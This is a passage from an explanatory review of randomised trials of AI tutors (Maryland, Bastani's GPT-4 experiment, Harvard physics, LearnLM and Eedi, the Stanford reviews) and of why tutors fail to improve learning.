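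This difference doesn't show that Goblins caused the gain, because students who choose to practise more may be more motivated anyway. The level of use is the more interesting result, though two problems a week is a low threshold. Only 6% of students used the website for half an hour a week, about as long as the average student in the Tennessee trial spent on Khan Academy.

### The Maryland trial

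Barshay contrasts Goblins with a University of Maryland trial in which an AI assistant seemed to do harm. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The researchers randomly chose half of the instructors to add the assistant, which was based on GPT-4o, to their course websites. It drew on the instructor's materials, and the instructor could set it to answer directly or to tutor.

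In courses that both groups taught, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, and their recorded participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university. The estimate is less certain across all courses, including those where the two groups taught similar but not identical subjects. It is a drop of 0.27 standard deviations in the October version of the paper and 0.29 in a conference version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, where it is not significant at the usual 5% level.

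These effects are very large for a tool that few students used. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those opened it just once. Bartanen argues that a tool used so little should have had almost no effect, and that the result is therefore not believable on its face.

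A rough calculation supports this objection. If the whole loss of 0.37 came from the 15% who used the assistant, each of them would have lost

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

on average, enough to take a middling student to the bottom 1% of the class. A few short conversations can't plausibly do that.

The assistant could have affected students who never opened it. For instance, its presence on the course page may have suggested that using AI was acceptable, and students may have turned to ChatGPT instead. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a blog post on the study, reports that grades also fell among non-users. But the same pattern would appear if the two groups of instructors simply differed. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders or a few who set fewer online quizzes could shift the averages, however many students they taught.

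The trial also provides little evidence about AI tutoring, because the assistant mostly wasn't set up to tutor. It answered directly by default, and only two instructors had it in tutoring mode at the end of the term. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of their requests, and for feedback on their own work in 0.7%. Liu, Sweet and colleagues say that their findings concern the assistant as they introduced it, and do not establish what a more guided tutor would do.

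The unused setting may be the most useful finding for a developer. These instructors could switch the assistant between two broad teaching modes, but almost none kept the change. A control that teachers have to find and switch on may make little difference, so the default matters a lot.

### Plain and guarded tutors

The best-known evidence that tutoring instructions matter comes from a field experiment in high-school maths. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) compared unrestricted GPT-4, a version limited to tutor-like guidance, and no AI. Students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam without it. They scored 17% lower than students who had never used the tool, according to the news site Machine Herald (2026). The tutor-like version avoided this harm.

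Anyone who looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that unrestricted GPT-4 was helping. Both versions used the same underlying model, so the experiment also shows why a tutor's behaviour is worth controlling. However, avoiding harm is a lower standard than teaching students more than they would learn without AI.

In some short studies, students have learned more with an AI tutor. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), Harvard physics students took one lesson in a well-designed class and another with an AI tutor, in random order. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. According to KQED, the tutor was instructed to give away only one step at a time and to encourage students to try each step themselves first. Students were tested immediately after each lesson, so the study doesn't show how much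 they remembered later.

In a UK trial, Google and the maths platform Eedi compared LearnLM, the model trained to follow teaching instructions, with human tutors. The trial involved 165 students in five secondary schools. When a student's answer revealed a misconception, Eedi opened a text chat. In randomly chosen sessions, a human tutor wrote the messages. In the others, LearnLM drafted them, and an expert tutor checked each draft before sending it. Students did at least as well in the LearnLM sessions as in those where a human tutor wrote the messages.

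This is a good result for LearnLM's drafts, but the expert could correct any message that revealed too much. The trial therefore doesn't show how well students would learn from LearnLM alone. Students also believed they were talking to a person, which may have made them more willing to answer.

In both of these studies, the conversation was part of the lesson or began without the student asking. In Tennessee, students had to start most conversations themselves, which may explain much of the contrast. This explanation is only plausible, because the students and the tests were also very different.

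### When holding back is the wrong choice

Restricting access to an AI tutor can make it less helpful. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a short time to study for an exam with a cash incentive. One group had only a textbook passage, another could also use an AI tutor throughout, and a third could use the tutor only after reading alone. Access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait.

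The restriction worked as intended but still had a downside for the students. It limited when they could use the tutor, not what the tutor could say, so the result doesn't contradict the high-school experiment with GPT-4. It does show that a rule that sounds like good teaching, such as "read first, then ask", can be wrong for a particular group.

Two other experiments changed something besides the tutor's replies. In one, Gallegos (2026) studied university students with an AI assistant for their course. Encouraging them to use it did not improve their results, but advising them on how to learn with it did. The advice led students to ask the assistant for different things, which made their conversations more like tutoring. It raised final-exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations and the chance of a passing grade by 12 percentage points.

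In an online Python course described by The Hechinger Report, half the students worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, the AI tutor continually adjusted the difficulty to each student's performance, and these students did better on the final exam. The choice of the next problem may matter as much as the tutor's next message, which is the focus of most work on pedagogical alignment.

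### What the Stanford reviews found

These trials make up a large part of a small literature. For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched more than 800 papers in March and found only 20 that could show whether AI caused a change in learning or teaching. None of the 20 tested AI with students in American schools. Students usually did better while they had the AI, but results were mixed once they no longer had it. Tools with teaching safeguards looked more promising than general chatbots.

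Stanford SCALE, the research initiative behind both reviews, published the follow-up in November. The follow-up includes 52 such papers, five of them on students in American schools. It covers studies published up to June 2026, so it does not include the Khanmigo or Maryland papers. According to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026), the review found that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

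That pattern only loosely supports the basic idea of pedagogical alignment, because explaining counts as helpful here, though guiding tutors are often told to avoid it. The review also warns against assuming that its findings apply to American schools in general.

More results should follow soon. Accelerate, a nonprofit that funds education research, reports in *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) that it commissioned independent evaluations of several classroom AI tools in 2025–26. It has promised to publish a summary of every evaluation, including those with disappointing results, which should make the published evidence less selective.

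### Three ways a tutor can fail

When students with an AI tutor learn no more than other students, the developer needs to know why, because each cause needs a different remedy. The tutor may fail to behave as intended, students may avoid using it, or they may use it and it may behave as intended, but its way of teaching doesn't help them learn.

**The tutor doesn't follow its instructions.** It gives the answer when told to hint, or asks another question when told to explain. Better control fixes this directly, and a developer can detect it from the conversations without waiting for exam results. None of the trials above clearly failed for this reason. Unrestricted GPT-4 and the Maryland assistant gave answers because of how they were set up. It is still a risk, since many of the tutors tested earlier gave in to a persistent simulated student, and a guarded tutor that gives in becomes much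 like an unguarded one.

**The best explanation of the Tennessee result is that students avoid the tutor.** In five out of six sessions with a mistake, the student wrote nothing, so Khanmigo had no message to reply to. Finer control over its replies cannot change that by itself. Having the tutor start the conversation after a mistake, making its help count towards the exercise, or having the teacher assign it all seem more likely to help, though none has solid evidence yet.

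Control over the tutor's behaviour could help indirectly if students leave because of how it replies. A teacher who sees that a student has stopped answering questions could switch the tutor to a short explanation, then back to questions for the next problem. Nobody has tested whether this keeps students talking. A fairly simple trial could compare a group that gets only questions with one that gets an explanation after the second unanswered question.

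A tutor can do what the teacher asked, and students can use it, even though another approach would have taught them more. This happened with the students who had to read before using the tutor. Better control makes a tutor follow the teacher's choice of approach more closely, even when it is a bad one. Most studies of control in this area don't test whether the chosen approach teaches students more. For instance, the teachers who steered PIVOT judged conversations with a simulated student, and the trial of the prompt router measured the quality of conversations and whether students went on to practise.

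But researchers need to control the tutor to find out which teaching works. They could randomly assign students who make the same mistake to get either a hint or an explanation, then give them a similar problem a week later with no tutor. This works only if the tutor makes the assigned move. Suppose it does so 80% of the time and otherwise makes the other move. Then 80% of the hint group and 20% of the explanation group get hints, and a true difference of 0.10 standard deviations between the two moves shows up as 0.06.

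Detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations with the usual 80% probability takes about 1,600 students in each group, and detecting 0.06 takes about 4,400. A tutor that follows instructions more reliably would therefore greatly reduce the number of students such experiments need, even if it taught no better at first.
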